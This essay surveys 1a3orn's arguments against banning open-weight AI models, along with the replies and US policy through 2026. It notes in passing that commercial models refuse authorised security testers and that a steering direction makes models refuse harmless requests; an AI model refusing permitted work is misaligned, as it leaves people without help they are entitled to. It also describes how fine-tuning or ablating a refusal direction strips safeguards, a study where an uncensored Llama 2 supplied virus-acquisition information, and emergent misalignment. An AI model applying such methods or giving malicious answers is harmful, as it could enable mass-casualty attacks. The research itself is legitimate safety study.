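# 1a3orn's arguments against restricting open-weight AI models

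## Who 1a3orn is and what the dispute over open weights is about

1a3orn is the pseudonym of a writer who argues that laws against releasing the weights of AI models rest on weak evidence and would do harm, including to safety. Weights are the numbers an AI system acquires in training. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights. If the developer keeps the weights private, the model is closed, and customers can use it only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor and refuse requests. The dispute is over whether governments should stop developers from publishing some weights, and if so, which ones.

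1a3orn writes mainly on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about the dangers of advanced AI, and on the EA Forum, a similar site for effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources. 1a3orn also posts on X. They usually write "open source" where others now write "open-weight".

Most of 1a3orn's case against restricting open weights is in two essays. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, from 4 July 2023, is a set of four short fictional scenes in which AI laws backfire, including one set in a world that has outlawed useful open models. *Propaganda or Science*, from 2 November 2023, checks the citations on bioterrorism in a prominent policy paper and finds little evidence behind them. On LessWrong, the first essay is listed with 225 points and 32 comments in the *Regulation and AI Risk*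 index, and the second with 194 points and 79 comments in the *Open Source AI* index.

1a3orn made the rest of the case in comments. In one, they argued that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots, mostly repackage information that was already public, and that well-meaning users would far outnumber malicious ones. On the EA Forum, they asked the AI governance team of a major funder whether it would hire someone who disagreed with the restrictions its grantees promote. They also listed AI safety organisations that had proposed bans, and noted that others had not.

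1a3orn opposes regulation but, unusually, judges it by its supporters' own standard, which is whether it reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Many other opponents of AI laws think this risk is far-fetched. In a July 2023 essay, 1a3orn describes ways they expect regulation "to make x-risk worse", an argument that matters even to readers who care only about preventing extinction. 1a3orn grants that open models have disadvantages, but criticizes advocates who never look for the disadvantages of their own proposals, calling this "closer to propaganda than actual policy work". The dispute is therefore less about values than about how much danger a released model adds and what a law against releasing it would do.

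### What a download allows

An LLM consists of billions of weights and a fairly short program that uses them to predict text. Training adjusts the weights, which come to encode nearly all of the model's abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The most obvious benefit of open weights is privacy, since a hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines and send no data to anyone. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes using open models where data cannot leave the building, where researchers must be able to reproduce a result, and where a court or regulator will want an audit trail. It adds that security testers with written permission to attack a client's systems find that commercial models often refuse to help, so a local model is for now their only reliable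 option.

Downloading a model also lets outside researchers study what happens inside it as it produces an answer, which a closed service normally hides. It allows fine-tuning as well, which is further training that changes how a model behaves. A company can fine-tune an open model for its own narrow task without asking the developer.

Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the full training code. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including computing hardware, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). They argue that each can be more or less open. They think sorting models into "open" and "closed" has done real damage because it makes outright prohibition look like one of two natural choices. Governments never came close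 to outlawing open-source software as such. Still, weights matter more for misuse than the other components, and the dispute has mostly been about them.

Releasing a model's weights is contentious for two reasons. The first is that the developer cannot reverse it. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its developer can quickly fix it or shut the model down. Once other people have copies of the weights, the developer cannot make them delete or update those copies.

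The second is that users can remove the safeguards. A closed model's safeguards include training that makes it refuse harmful requests, filters that check what goes in and out, and staff who can suspend an account. The filters and staff are part of the service, so they do not come with the download. The trained refusals do, but fine-tuning can undo them. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that a creator may train a model not to hack, but anyone in the world can then retrain it to hack.

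Hardly anyone disputes either point. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the most prominent recent defence of open models, from a group of technology companies, concedes that released weights pass out of the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The companies and 1a3orn deny that these facts justify prohibition. A model that nobody can recall is a serious problem only if it can do serious damage that people could not do without it, and whether it can is an empirical question about particular models.

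### What people mean by restriction

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using one word for measures that have very different effects.

The simplest restriction is a ban, either on publishing weights or on using models that someone else has published. In 2026, officials in Washington reportedly considered a ban of the second kind, which would have barred American companies from using Chinese open models. A ban on use does little against misuse because it mainly stops law-abiding American businesses, and terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among them, as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out.

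Licensing above a compute threshold requires a developer to get permission for any model whose training took more than a set number of calculations. Regulators like compute as a measure because they can know it before the model exists, but it is a crude guide to danger. The effect of a licence on open models depends on its conditions. If a licensee must monitor its users, no open model can qualify, and the licence amounts to a ban. 1a3orn imagines such a licence in a July 2023 essay. California came close to this with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Nobel and colleagues read the bill as imposing duties after release that the developer of a powerful open model could not have performed.

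Liability with compulsory insurance makes developers pay for harm that others do with their models and buy cover in advance, but it doesn't forbid anything. A closed developer can limit its exposure by cutting off a dangerous customer. Developers can't do this once they have published a model's weights, so an insurer would have to price an open-ended risk and might well decline to. 1a3orn counts absolute liability for any harm as a de facto ban. A milder rule, under which developers are liable only for carelessness, would not have that effect. The law is currently unsettled. Mishcon de Reya found no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases a powerful open model that later enables a large attack.

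Testing before release is the most widely supported measure. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, suggested a version of it in *Thoughts on open source AI* in November 2023, the day after 1a3orn's audit appeared, though he said he only about half endorsed the post. His tests would cover fine-tuned versions of a model as well as the original, because testing a model with its refusals intact reveals little about what people will do with it a week after release. Testing is only a disclosure rule if the developer of a model that fails just has to publish the result, but it becomes a licensing requirement if a regulator can refuse permission to release the model.

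Finally, a rule might require a developer to offer a new model as a closed service for some months before publishing the weights. This would give defenders a head start and let the developer see how people misuse the model. Even without such a rule, the best open models trail the best closed ones, by about six months according to Alexander and by three months on average according to an estimate cited by Nobel and colleagues. But that gap is a result of competition, and nothing guarantees that it will last or that anyone will use the time well.

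### Policy from 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, three days before 1a3orn published the bioterrorism audit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report to the government on the training and testing of the largest AI models. The order did not restrict open weights, but it directed the Commerce Department to study them and make recommendations. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy.

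In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights and build the capacity to respond to them, but not to restrict open weights for now. It focused on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models and other technologies, which is close to the comparison 1a3orn had demanded. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan that July.

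The dispute over open weights flared up again in the summer of 2026, but the first binding restriction applied to closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Supporters of control could take this as proof that governments can still stop a closed model, while businesses built on the two models could see it as a reason not to depend on closed models.

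Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, then approached the performance of the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of improper distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is much cheaper than training from scratch.

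The industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July. Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models. The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside scrutiny finds flaws a closed developer would miss. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

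Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a company statement he published on 27 July, Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asks instead for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He accepts much of the letter but rejects both of its claims about safety as unproven. He thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop, and that wide access helps attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where defence can take years. He wants tests to settle such questions.

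It is fair to ask how far this is from a restriction. Amodei had said in June that the government should have the power to block new models that present certain risks, as Fiegerman (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*. Combined with mandatory testing, that power would mean some weights could never lawfully be released. Alexander called the statement ambiguous for a related reason: it welcomes models without dangerous capabilities but gives little indication of how to treat the others, and the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Commercial interest doesn't help settle who is right, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

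Meanwhile, the government moved the other way. A June executive order set up voluntary testing of advanced models before release, and officials explained the details to the companies in early August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the scheme covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It exempts American open models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that open release is riskier. Two months later, the administration had still not published the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). In September, a bill advanced in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

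Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the United States had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on its trade blacklist, though it was using bans on government purchases against them. 1a3orn criticised the AI safety movement in 2023 for seeking bans, but the movement is mostly not seeking them now. Alexander knew of no safety organisation that made open weights central to its campaigning, although a few backed policies that would rule them out as a side effect. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still pressing lawmakers to keep such models available.

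## The case that banning open weights would do harm

In 2023, 1a3orn argued in fiction and in comments that even if releasing a model adds some danger, a law against releasing it could add more. They wrote the four stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* to illustrate patterns, not to predict events, and some are deliberately incompatible. But they strongly expected more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed. The story about open models mixes complaints about bans and concentrated power. 1a3orn admitted this in a follow-up comment, where they listed separate arguments against a ban and warned that all of them were disputable.

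### Competition with the largest developers

In the story, two men sit on a porch, out of work because three AI companies have taken over most of the economy. The companies make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States, hand out food, keep order and more or less dictate policy to the government. One of the men used to work on open models, which were mostly small and often built for particular jobs. Then a law required a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and only a closed service could meet the licence's conditions. People who had run their own models had to buy from the big developers, whose profits doubled.

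1a3orn makes the point more directly in the follow-up comment. Open models compete with companies such as OpenAI. If most existential risk comes from well-funded developers training ever more capable systems, which 1a3orn calls a "big if", then banning open models would give more money to the organisations causing most of the risk.

The economic argument is plausible, because a free model that comes close to the best closed ones, as Kimi K3 did in 2026, limits what closed developers can charge. But it treats open developers and frontier developers as separate groups, when they often overlap. Meta, for example, was already very rich when it released its Llama models. One participant in the forum debates pointed out that any rule limiting how large a model OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic can train would also limit Meta and the French developer Mistral. A cap on training would most restrict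 the developers of the largest models, which are mostly closed. So 1a3orn's argument is much stronger against a rule that restricts only publication than against a limit on training that applies to everyone.

Competition may also make the leading companies hurry. A developer whose product will have a free rival in six months has a reason to train the next one sooner, and haste is among the main fears of people worried about extinction. 1a3orn doesn't weigh this effect against the lost profits. Closed developers have grown enormously since 2023 even though open models were freely available, so open competition has not left them short of money.

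### Tools for looking inside a model

1a3orn also argues that people who can see and alter weights will come to understand AI systems better. They compare this to programming with a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program halfway and inspect what it is doing. Without one, the programmer changes the code until it seems to work. 1a3orn thinks closed AI gets a whole civilisation into the habit of making changes and hoping they work, and that over time the influence of open weights on this habit could be "really huge".

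1a3orn names three methods that were crude at the time and that open weights might turn into everyday tools. Inference-time intervention adjusts a model's internal state as it answers, for instance to make its answers more truthful. LEACE erases a chosen concept from that internal state. The third method is activation vectors.

An LLM passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. To make an activation vector, a researcher runs the model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, then subtracts the "Hate" activations at one layer from the "Love" activations at the same layer. The difference is a rough direction from hate to love. The researcher then adds a multiple of it to the activations at that layer while the model processes a new prompt. Turner and colleagues tried this in *Activation Addition* (2023)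 on GPT-2 XL, an open model from OpenAI, with a prompt that began "I hate you because". The unaltered model continued with an insult and the altered one with a declaration of love.

The method needs no training and doesn't change the weights. But the researcher has to read and overwrite numbers in the middle of the model's calculation, which an ordinary closed service doesn't allow. OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2 XL for fear of misuse, then published it later in 2019.

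Researchers have since learned a good deal from open weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues used much the same subtraction to compare harmful requests with harmless ones. In each of 13 open chat models, they found a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because it helps explain how safety training works and also provides an easy way to undo it.

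Some of this research has used closed models. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that some of them then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They did much of this work on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, through a paid fine-tuning service, but also saw the effect in open models. Other researchers then reproduced it in much smaller open models, where they could look for the cause inside the network. Anthropic did some of the best-known work of this kind in 2024 on its own closed model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The research is possible without open weights, but their availability largely determines how many people can do it and whether outsiders can check the results.

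The best reply to 1a3orn is that most of this work used models that few people now propose to ban. A rule that covered only the most capable models would leave researchers with GPT-2 XL and its many successors, and a government could give approved researchers special access to the rest. 1a3orn expresses doubts about official approval in another of the July 2023 stories, in which a small group asks a new AI agency for computing power to run a harmless interpretability experiment. The agency keeps turning the group down while it approves large laboratories and defence contractors, whose requests fit its forms. It is harder to say whether small models are good enough for the research, since some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable ones. The civilisation-wide habit has not really formed outside research. Most companies that adapt open models probably still do it by fine-tuning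 and trial and error.

### Attackers and defenders with the same model

1a3orn expects open models to make the world less fragile. In the follow-up comment, they say that open developers tend to build more specific models than closed developers, and that these models are mostly harmless and can strengthen society's weak points. On the EA Forum, they added that for each person who asks an open model to destroy the world, thousands will ask how to defend against some specific harm, and that LLMs are better at narrow questions than at grand ones. 1a3orn notes that encyclopedias, the internet and public education also make bad people more capable, yet almost everyone thinks they are worth it.

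This argument rested on what LLMs were like in 2023. 1a3orn described them as compressed versions of existing information that could not generalise far from their training data or replace even a junior software engineer. A model like that makes people more competent in general without giving anyone a new weapon, but the description no longer fits today's LLMs.

The change also matters for narrow models, because one that is harmless by itself may be less so once a general model can run it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published the policy paper whose citations 1a3orn audited. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points to evidence that LLMs which write code and carry out long tasks can now operate specialised biological models. This opens the tools to novices and lets experts test far more designs. GovAI also forecasts that such agents could help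 people strip the safeguards from biological models or build new models for harmful ends.

A further weakness in the argument from numbers came up in December 2023 under *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, a post by Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics. Kaufman first notes that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, which favours 1a3orn. He expects the future to be worse, partly because causing a pandemic takes less and less knowledge, talent and resources. Also, once one person could kill nearly everyone, the threat would include people who think the world would be better without humans and who have no interest in smaller attacks. For example, he imagines one of them getting help from an uncensored open model two generations beyond GPT-4.

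A commenter objected that Kaufman had imagined a terrorist with the new model but everyone else with 2023 technology. The commenter said that police forces and companies that make biological materials to order would have the model too. Those companies could use it to spot suspicious orders, but they would need a version that would describe the threat. The commenter guessed that equal gains in intelligence favour attackers at first, because people can invent an attack faster than they can harden a target, but favour defenders in the long run.

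Kaufman replied that he was not assuming only the attacker had the model. He argued that biology, at least for now, favours attackers much more than defenders. Screening of orders was far from universal, and no law required it. He didn't object to giving defenders a model first, but he thought they needed far longer than the roughly 90 days customary in computer security. Before a wide release he wanted identity checks on customers, good screening, restricted access to biological design tools, monitoring for new pathogens and much better protective equipment. With all that in place, he didn't think the open model would make people appreciably less safe.

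Kaufman makes the stronger argument about biology in this exchange. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best, and thousands of well-meaning users can't undo one successful attack. But his reply also implies that the danger depends on screening, monitoring and equipment, which governments can improve without restricting open models.

Another commenter questioned why Kaufman feared amateurs with LLMs more than experts with laboratories, when the FBI had blamed the 2001 letters on a biodefence scientist. Kaufman agreed that it would be wrong to fear amateurs more today, but he feared this would change, because biological tools are spreading quickly while the number of people at top laboratories stays about the same. 1a3orn similarly argued in the EA Forum comment that if the main threat is from well-resourced groups that could get an LLM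 anyway, a ban does little to stop them and takes a means of defence away from everyone else.

### How rules behave once they exist

The two remaining stories from July 2023 are about regulation that goes wrong. In one, an engineer on a company's safety team suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to fix a trivial weakness in face recognition instead because the safety agency's outdated rules require it. In the other, a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies. Researchers move abroad, and within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the work now happens in countries less concerned with safety. 1a3orn didn't think this exact sequence was likely. But the underlying worry is more serious now than in 2023 because of the rise of Chinese open models, which an American ban on publishing weights would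 not apply to.

One commenter answered that supporters of regulation accept that it often misfires, but want to try anyway because they think leaving advanced AI unregulated is even more likely to end in disaster. That is a reasonable answer to someone who opposes every rule, but it doesn't show that a rule against open weights in particular would reduce the risk.

#### Liability and insurance

The sharpest dispute about a particular rule was over insurance. SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose experiments 1a3orn had criticised, proposed making developers liable for catastrophes involving their models and requiring them to insure against the risk. One of its researchers defended this under *Propaganda or Science* as more modest than a ban. 1a3orn replied that it was a ban that only "sounds less like a ban". They argued that if the government had required such insurance for open-source software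 in 1995, 99.9% of that software would never have been released and there would be no open-source industry today, and they expected the same for AI.

Supporters in the thread answered that the price of insurance would depend on the risk. One suggested that liability should apply only to catastrophes, such as those causing hundreds of deaths or $100 million in damage. If the risk is high, insurance will be expensive and companies may keep their models closed, but it will be cheap even for an open model if the risk is demonstrably low.

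A SecureBio employee set out the reasoning in steps, using 1a3orn's own two tests, the substitution and blocker principles:

1. LLMs without safeguards will soon give dangerous help that people can't easily get elsewhere, and that removes a real obstacle, if they don't already.
2. Good safeguards would stop a finished model from giving that help.
3. Anyone with the weights can currently remove the safeguards.
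4. Liability would therefore push developers to invent safeguards that users can't remove, give them and their insurers a reason to estimate misuse carefully, and discourage release in the meantime.

The employee added that only the first step relied on information too dangerous to publish, but the other three steps matter only if the first is true.

Another commenter thought that insurance would attract lawsuits whether or not the developer was at fault, because buying it proves that the developer knew of a risk and can pay. Knowledge of the risk matters less under strict liability, where a court doesn't ask whether anyone was careless, but the developer's ability to pay would still be a reason to sue.

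The history of software partly supports 1a3orn. Choi (2025) writes in *Tainted Source Code* that open-source software has long escaped liability for the harm it causes, helped by its licence terms and by contributors who are often unpaid, scattered and anonymous. So the industry grew up without the burden 1a3orn describes, but people other than the programmers bore some of the harm. Choi also thinks that attacks through widely shared code have made bad open-source software an urgent problem, and that current remedies are unlikely to do much about it.

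The comparison with 1995 is weaker for the narrow version of the proposal. A volunteer who wrote a text editor could not have caused hundreds of deaths, and the developers of today's most capable open models are companies that can afford insurance. The harder problem is finding an insurer willing to sell it. Insurers have no past claims from which to price an AI-assisted pandemic, and the losses could exceed what any of them could pay. The American nuclear power industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, and Congress dealt with it by capping the industry's liability. Without a similar cap, compulsory insurance could well amount to the ban that 1a3orn expects.

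One reader of the thread proposed avoiding the problem by leaving professional-level material on the most dangerous subjects out of the training data. The developer would then show a regulator that the model lacked this knowledge. Fine-tuning can easily undo a trained refusal, but restoring missing knowledge would take expensive further training, sensitive material and rare skill. 1a3orn is sympathetic to this idea. The SecureBio researchers claimed that their model had learned nothing from extra training on virology papers, and 1a3orn treats this claim as evidence that models without such knowledge would be safe to release.

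#### Limits that only tighten

Supporters of restrictions sometimes present them as temporary. One reader of the audit thought the existing studies, though flawed, justified a temporary law while researchers did better ones. 1a3orn replied that they would worry much less if they could believe that a law would be temporary, or that limits would loosen once tests showed that models of a given size were safe. They could believe neither, because regulators avoid risk, rules usually grow, and some campaigners, such as the group PauseAI, already wanted much lower limits than the government had set. A believable promise from the AI safety movement to push for limits that rise over time would have reassured 1a3orn. The reader then conceded that the law probably would not be temporary, because they expected better tests to confirm the danger.

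1a3orn's forecast has not held up so far in the United States. President Trump rescinded the 2023 executive order, with its reporting threshold for large models, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. But a law with its own agency and staff is much harder to remove than an order a president can cancel with a signature, so the claim has been tested only on a rule that was easy to undo.

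#### Surveillance and power struggles

1a3orn argued on the EA Forum that the more powerful people believe LLMs are, the more oppressive the rules against them will become, and the harder people will fight over control of the regulator. The follow-up comment mentions a "surveillance state" as one possible result.

A supporter of controls replied that regulation need only cover a few choke points in the supply of computer hardware, as it does in many other industries. But the same person was open to limits on the hardware or data that private individuals may own, which is close to what 1a3orn fears. Another said that the necessary powers would be dystopian for most new technologies but not for something comparable to nuclear or biological weapons. How much policing a ban needs depends on what it forbids. Only a few companies can train a leading model, so a government can monitor them without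 monitoring anyone else. Enforcing a ban on possessing or using weights that are already public would require searching private computers.

### The costs 1a3orn concedes

In the follow-up comment, 1a3orn lists two drawbacks of open weights and says that people must weigh them against the benefits. One is that nobody could pause AI development if an AI that doesn't share human goals were close to improving itself too fast for people to control. A government can order a company to stop work on a closed model, but if the weights are public, others can continue from the latest release.

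This is hard to reconcile with 1a3orn's argument about competition. If frontier developers are the main source of extinction risk, the power to stop them is one of the most valuable a government could have, and open weights would weaken it. How much they would weaken it depends on what people with copies could do. A pause on large training runs would still achieve most of its purpose if those people could only run and adjust the current model, but very little if they could use it to build a more capable successor on modest hardware.

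The other cost is a world with many competing powers. 1a3orn, who clearly doesn't want a single dominant power, counts this as a cost only for people who do. In the story on the porch, one man says that coordination is easier when only a few companies have power, and his friend calls this "historically undeniable", both sarcastically. But a person can dislike monopolies and still fear a world in which many groups could each cause a catastrophe, because safety would then depend on every one of them holding back.

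## The audit of the bioterrorism evidence and the replies to it

A ban might be justified despite its drawbacks if open models made a biological attack much more likely. Many people in AI policy thought in 2023 that they would, and 1a3orn looked into why. *Propaganda or Science* audits one policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which GovAI published earlier that year. GovAI concluded that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release, at least at first, and gave help with biological weapons as one reason. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in the paper and decided that none gave good evidence for a ban.

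1a3orn treated the paper as a sample of the whole field, partly because several AI policy researchers had publicly praised it. This was careless because, as a commenter noticed, all of these researchers were co-authors. One of them added that they had only complimented the lead author and said they were pleased to have contributed. But that co-author thought the criticism of the biological literature was valid, and the commenter still considered the paper a passable sample.

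### Two tests for the evidence

1a3orn first set out what good evidence would have to show. Under the substitution principle, an LLM adds danger only if it provides information that people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks, videos or other sources. For example, stopping a model from explaining gunpowder is pointless when any encyclopedia explains it.

Under the blocker principle, lacking that information must be a significant obstacle for attackers. 1a3orn compares this to nuclear weapons, where the hard part is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. 1a3orn cites a paper by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that developing a working biological weapon is far harder than learning the basic science. 1a3orn was puzzled that people so worried about bioterrorism had never discussed this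 good news.

1a3orn considers these tests a minimum and thinks a serious policy paper would also weigh the added danger against the good that open models might do.

### Background papers and company statements

Some of GovAI's citations were only background. Two described systems in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, carried out chemistry tasks with outside tools. Human experts had designed 17 tools for one system, and 1a3orn doubted that anyone able to set up such a system would need the LLM. A third citation, a statement from a biosecurity meeting, mostly referred to government documents. 1a3orn thought it showed that officials were worried, but not that their worries were justified.

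GovAI also cited OpenAI's safety report for GPT-4 for the claim that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds. 1a3orn found only a remark there that an uncensored version had done this with compounds "publicly available online", which suggests that the internet might have been just as useful. One commenter thought the citation was fair because it supported a reasonable guess about what later models would do. In another test that GovAI cited, GPT-4 found and ordered a chemical, but the tester had first given it four specialist tools, and the chemical resembled a cancer drug.

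Anthropic's statements were more serious. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. The company reported that the models sometimes gave expert-level answers, and that an LLM without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but worried that it could become a real danger within two or three years. Amodei told Congress much the same.

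1a3orn accepted this as "more than zero evidence" but objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check it. The company hadn't said whether the experts also spent 150 hours with a search engine, or whether textbooks would have provided the same information. This is a fair objection to basing a law on the statements but a weaker reason for ignoring them, since the experts, unlike their critics, had seen the models' answers.

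### The missing control group

1a3orn counted the two remaining papers as attempts at science. One, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse*, reports no experiments. It suggests that LLMs might have helped some past weapons programmes whose scientists lacked specialist knowledge, but leaves open how much better LLMs are than search engines at teaching that knowledge. It calls the risks "still largely speculative". GovAI cited the paper to support a claim about what highly capable models could do, and 1a3orn thought readers would expect more behind the citation than a call for further research.

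The other, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology*, describes an exercise in which three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots, including GPT-4 and some open models, how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and described in general terms how a person might obtain them. No group tried the same task with only a search engine. After a few searches, 1a3orn believed that a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material.

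An uncontrolled exercise like this can show that chatbots will discuss a subject, but not that they make an attack easier than it already was. GovAI nevertheless cited it twice, once for the claim that models could reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research. The overview paper and the statement from the biosecurity meeting cited it too. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited it to support an unqualified prediction that AI would increase the number of people able to commit bioterrorism. A reader who saw all these references could easily mistake one exercise for several independent findings.

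While 1a3orn was writing, a team linked to SecureBio released a second study, on whether publishing the weights of more capable LLMs would give many people access to pandemic viruses. Participants, whose knowledge of biology ranged from college to graduate level, tried to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus by entering openly malicious prompts into two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model. One version had its original safeguards. The researchers had fine-tuned the other to remove its refusals and trained it on virology papers. They then scored the conversations against a private checklist of the information an attacker would need.

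The original model usually refused. The altered model gave some participants nearly all of the key information, though nobody got everything. The study compared a model with safeguards to one without, so it shows that removing safeguards changes what a model will say, which matters for open weights. It doesn't show how far the participants would have got without an LLM, and they could search the web throughout. The researchers had compiled the checklist from public sources themselves, so at least experts could find the information without a chatbot.

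1a3orn and others also complained that the researchers had trained a model on public virology papers and then blamed the model for what it had learned. On 1 November 2023, the team posted a second version of the paper, which stated that the extra training had not appreciably helped. 1a3orn accused them of adding this to avoid the criticism, because the paper contained no experiment comparing an uncensored model with and without the virology training. A co-author commenting as a_g wrote that the team had been able to assess this. The claim may be true, but readers couldn't check it, so 1a3orn shouldn't have relied on it when arguing for models with the dangerous material left out.

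### Convenience

The SecureBio team had anticipated the complaint about search engines. They said they were concerned about ease, because LLMs simplify information for non-experts and put it in one place, and people are more likely to attempt what looks feasible. 1a3orn answered with a parody set in a world where good internet search arrived only in 2020, reprinting the team's paragraph with "Google search" in place of "LLMs". The altered paragraph read just as well, yet few people would take it as a reason to outlaw search engines.

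Although the parody shows that convenience alone can't justify a ban, convenience may still do harm. freedomandutility (2023) soon brought the audit to the EA Forum in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, and Chris Leong replied on both sites that the substitution principle was framed wrongly. He cited a familiar LessWrong idea that trivial inconveniences put off a surprising number of people, so an LLM could make things worse even if all its information were available elsewhere. Another commenter compared this to building a web application, which anyone can learn to do from free material, though asking ChatGPT to do it is much quicker.

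1a3orn's principle allows for "only a little inconvenience", so the disagreement is about how much inconvenience an LLM saves. Saving one search wouldn't matter to someone willing to spend months planning a massacre, but saving hundreds, and having each confusing result explained, might determine whether that person ever finished. Only an experiment with a control group could measure this effect.

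### Is knowledge the obstacle?

To explain the blocker principle, 1a3orn supposes that something other than knowledge makes up 99.9% of the difficulty of building a biological weapon. An LLM could then remove only the remaining 0.1%, so it would add only marginally to the danger. This sounds right but isn't, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. (Neither side of the dispute used it.)

Suppose an attacker must first get the necessary knowledge, with probability k, and then manufacture the weapon, with probability m, so the chance of success is k × m. If a model raises k from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of success becomes five times as large, however small m is. It rises from 0.1% to 0.5% if m is 1%, and from one in ten million to one in two million if m is one in a million. Dividing difficulty into shares makes sense for quantities that add up, such as hours of work, but the chances of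 completing several necessary steps multiply.

But if k is already 0.95, because would-be attackers can nearly always learn what they need, even perfect knowledge raises the chance of success by only about 5%. So it matters a great deal whether people who want to cause a pandemic currently fail for lack of knowledge. If m is tiny, the absolute risk stays small even after a fivefold increase. 1a3orn could be right that the danger is slight, but they would need evidence about k and m to show it.

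In an EA Forum comment on freedomandutility's post, SammyDMartin reasoned similarly. He thought AI might have raised the risk of bioterrorism by about 20%, which he considered unacceptable because the risk was already too high. Minh Nguyen, who described himself as practically a layman, agreed that LLMs speed up one of several steps but thought restricting them was as disproportionate as restricting the internet to prevent terrorism.

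The calculation assumes that a model helps with knowledge but not manufacture. a_g disputed this. Much of laboratory work is working out what went wrong and what to try next, and a_g thought an LLM could answer the questions a beginner would otherwise take to a senior student. They also thought materials and equipment were easier to get than most people assume. A commenter with a degree in molecular biology disagreed, saying that most barriers were practical and that anyone able to follow an LLM's complicated instructions could probably find the information elsewhere. This commenter worried more about people who already had training and laboratory access.

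1a3orn replied to a_g that closed models would answer the same beginner's questions. They guessed that people could phrase more than 80% of the relevant laboratory questions innocently, so a ban on open models would leave most of the supposed danger in place unless closed models also stopped teaching biology. This is a strong objection to treating open weights as the whole problem, but 1a3orn considers each question separately. The developer of a closed model can notice when a series of innocent-sounding questions is dangerous taken together, and a_g proposed combining identity checks with safeguards.

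### Present models and future ones

Several commenters said that 1a3orn had attacked a claim nobody was making. elifland pointed out that GovAI had not recommended banning existing open models. GovAI says so in a footnote to the policy paper and adds that it makes no prediction about the next generation. It argued that developers should assess a model's risks and be willing to keep it closed if the risks outweighed the benefits.

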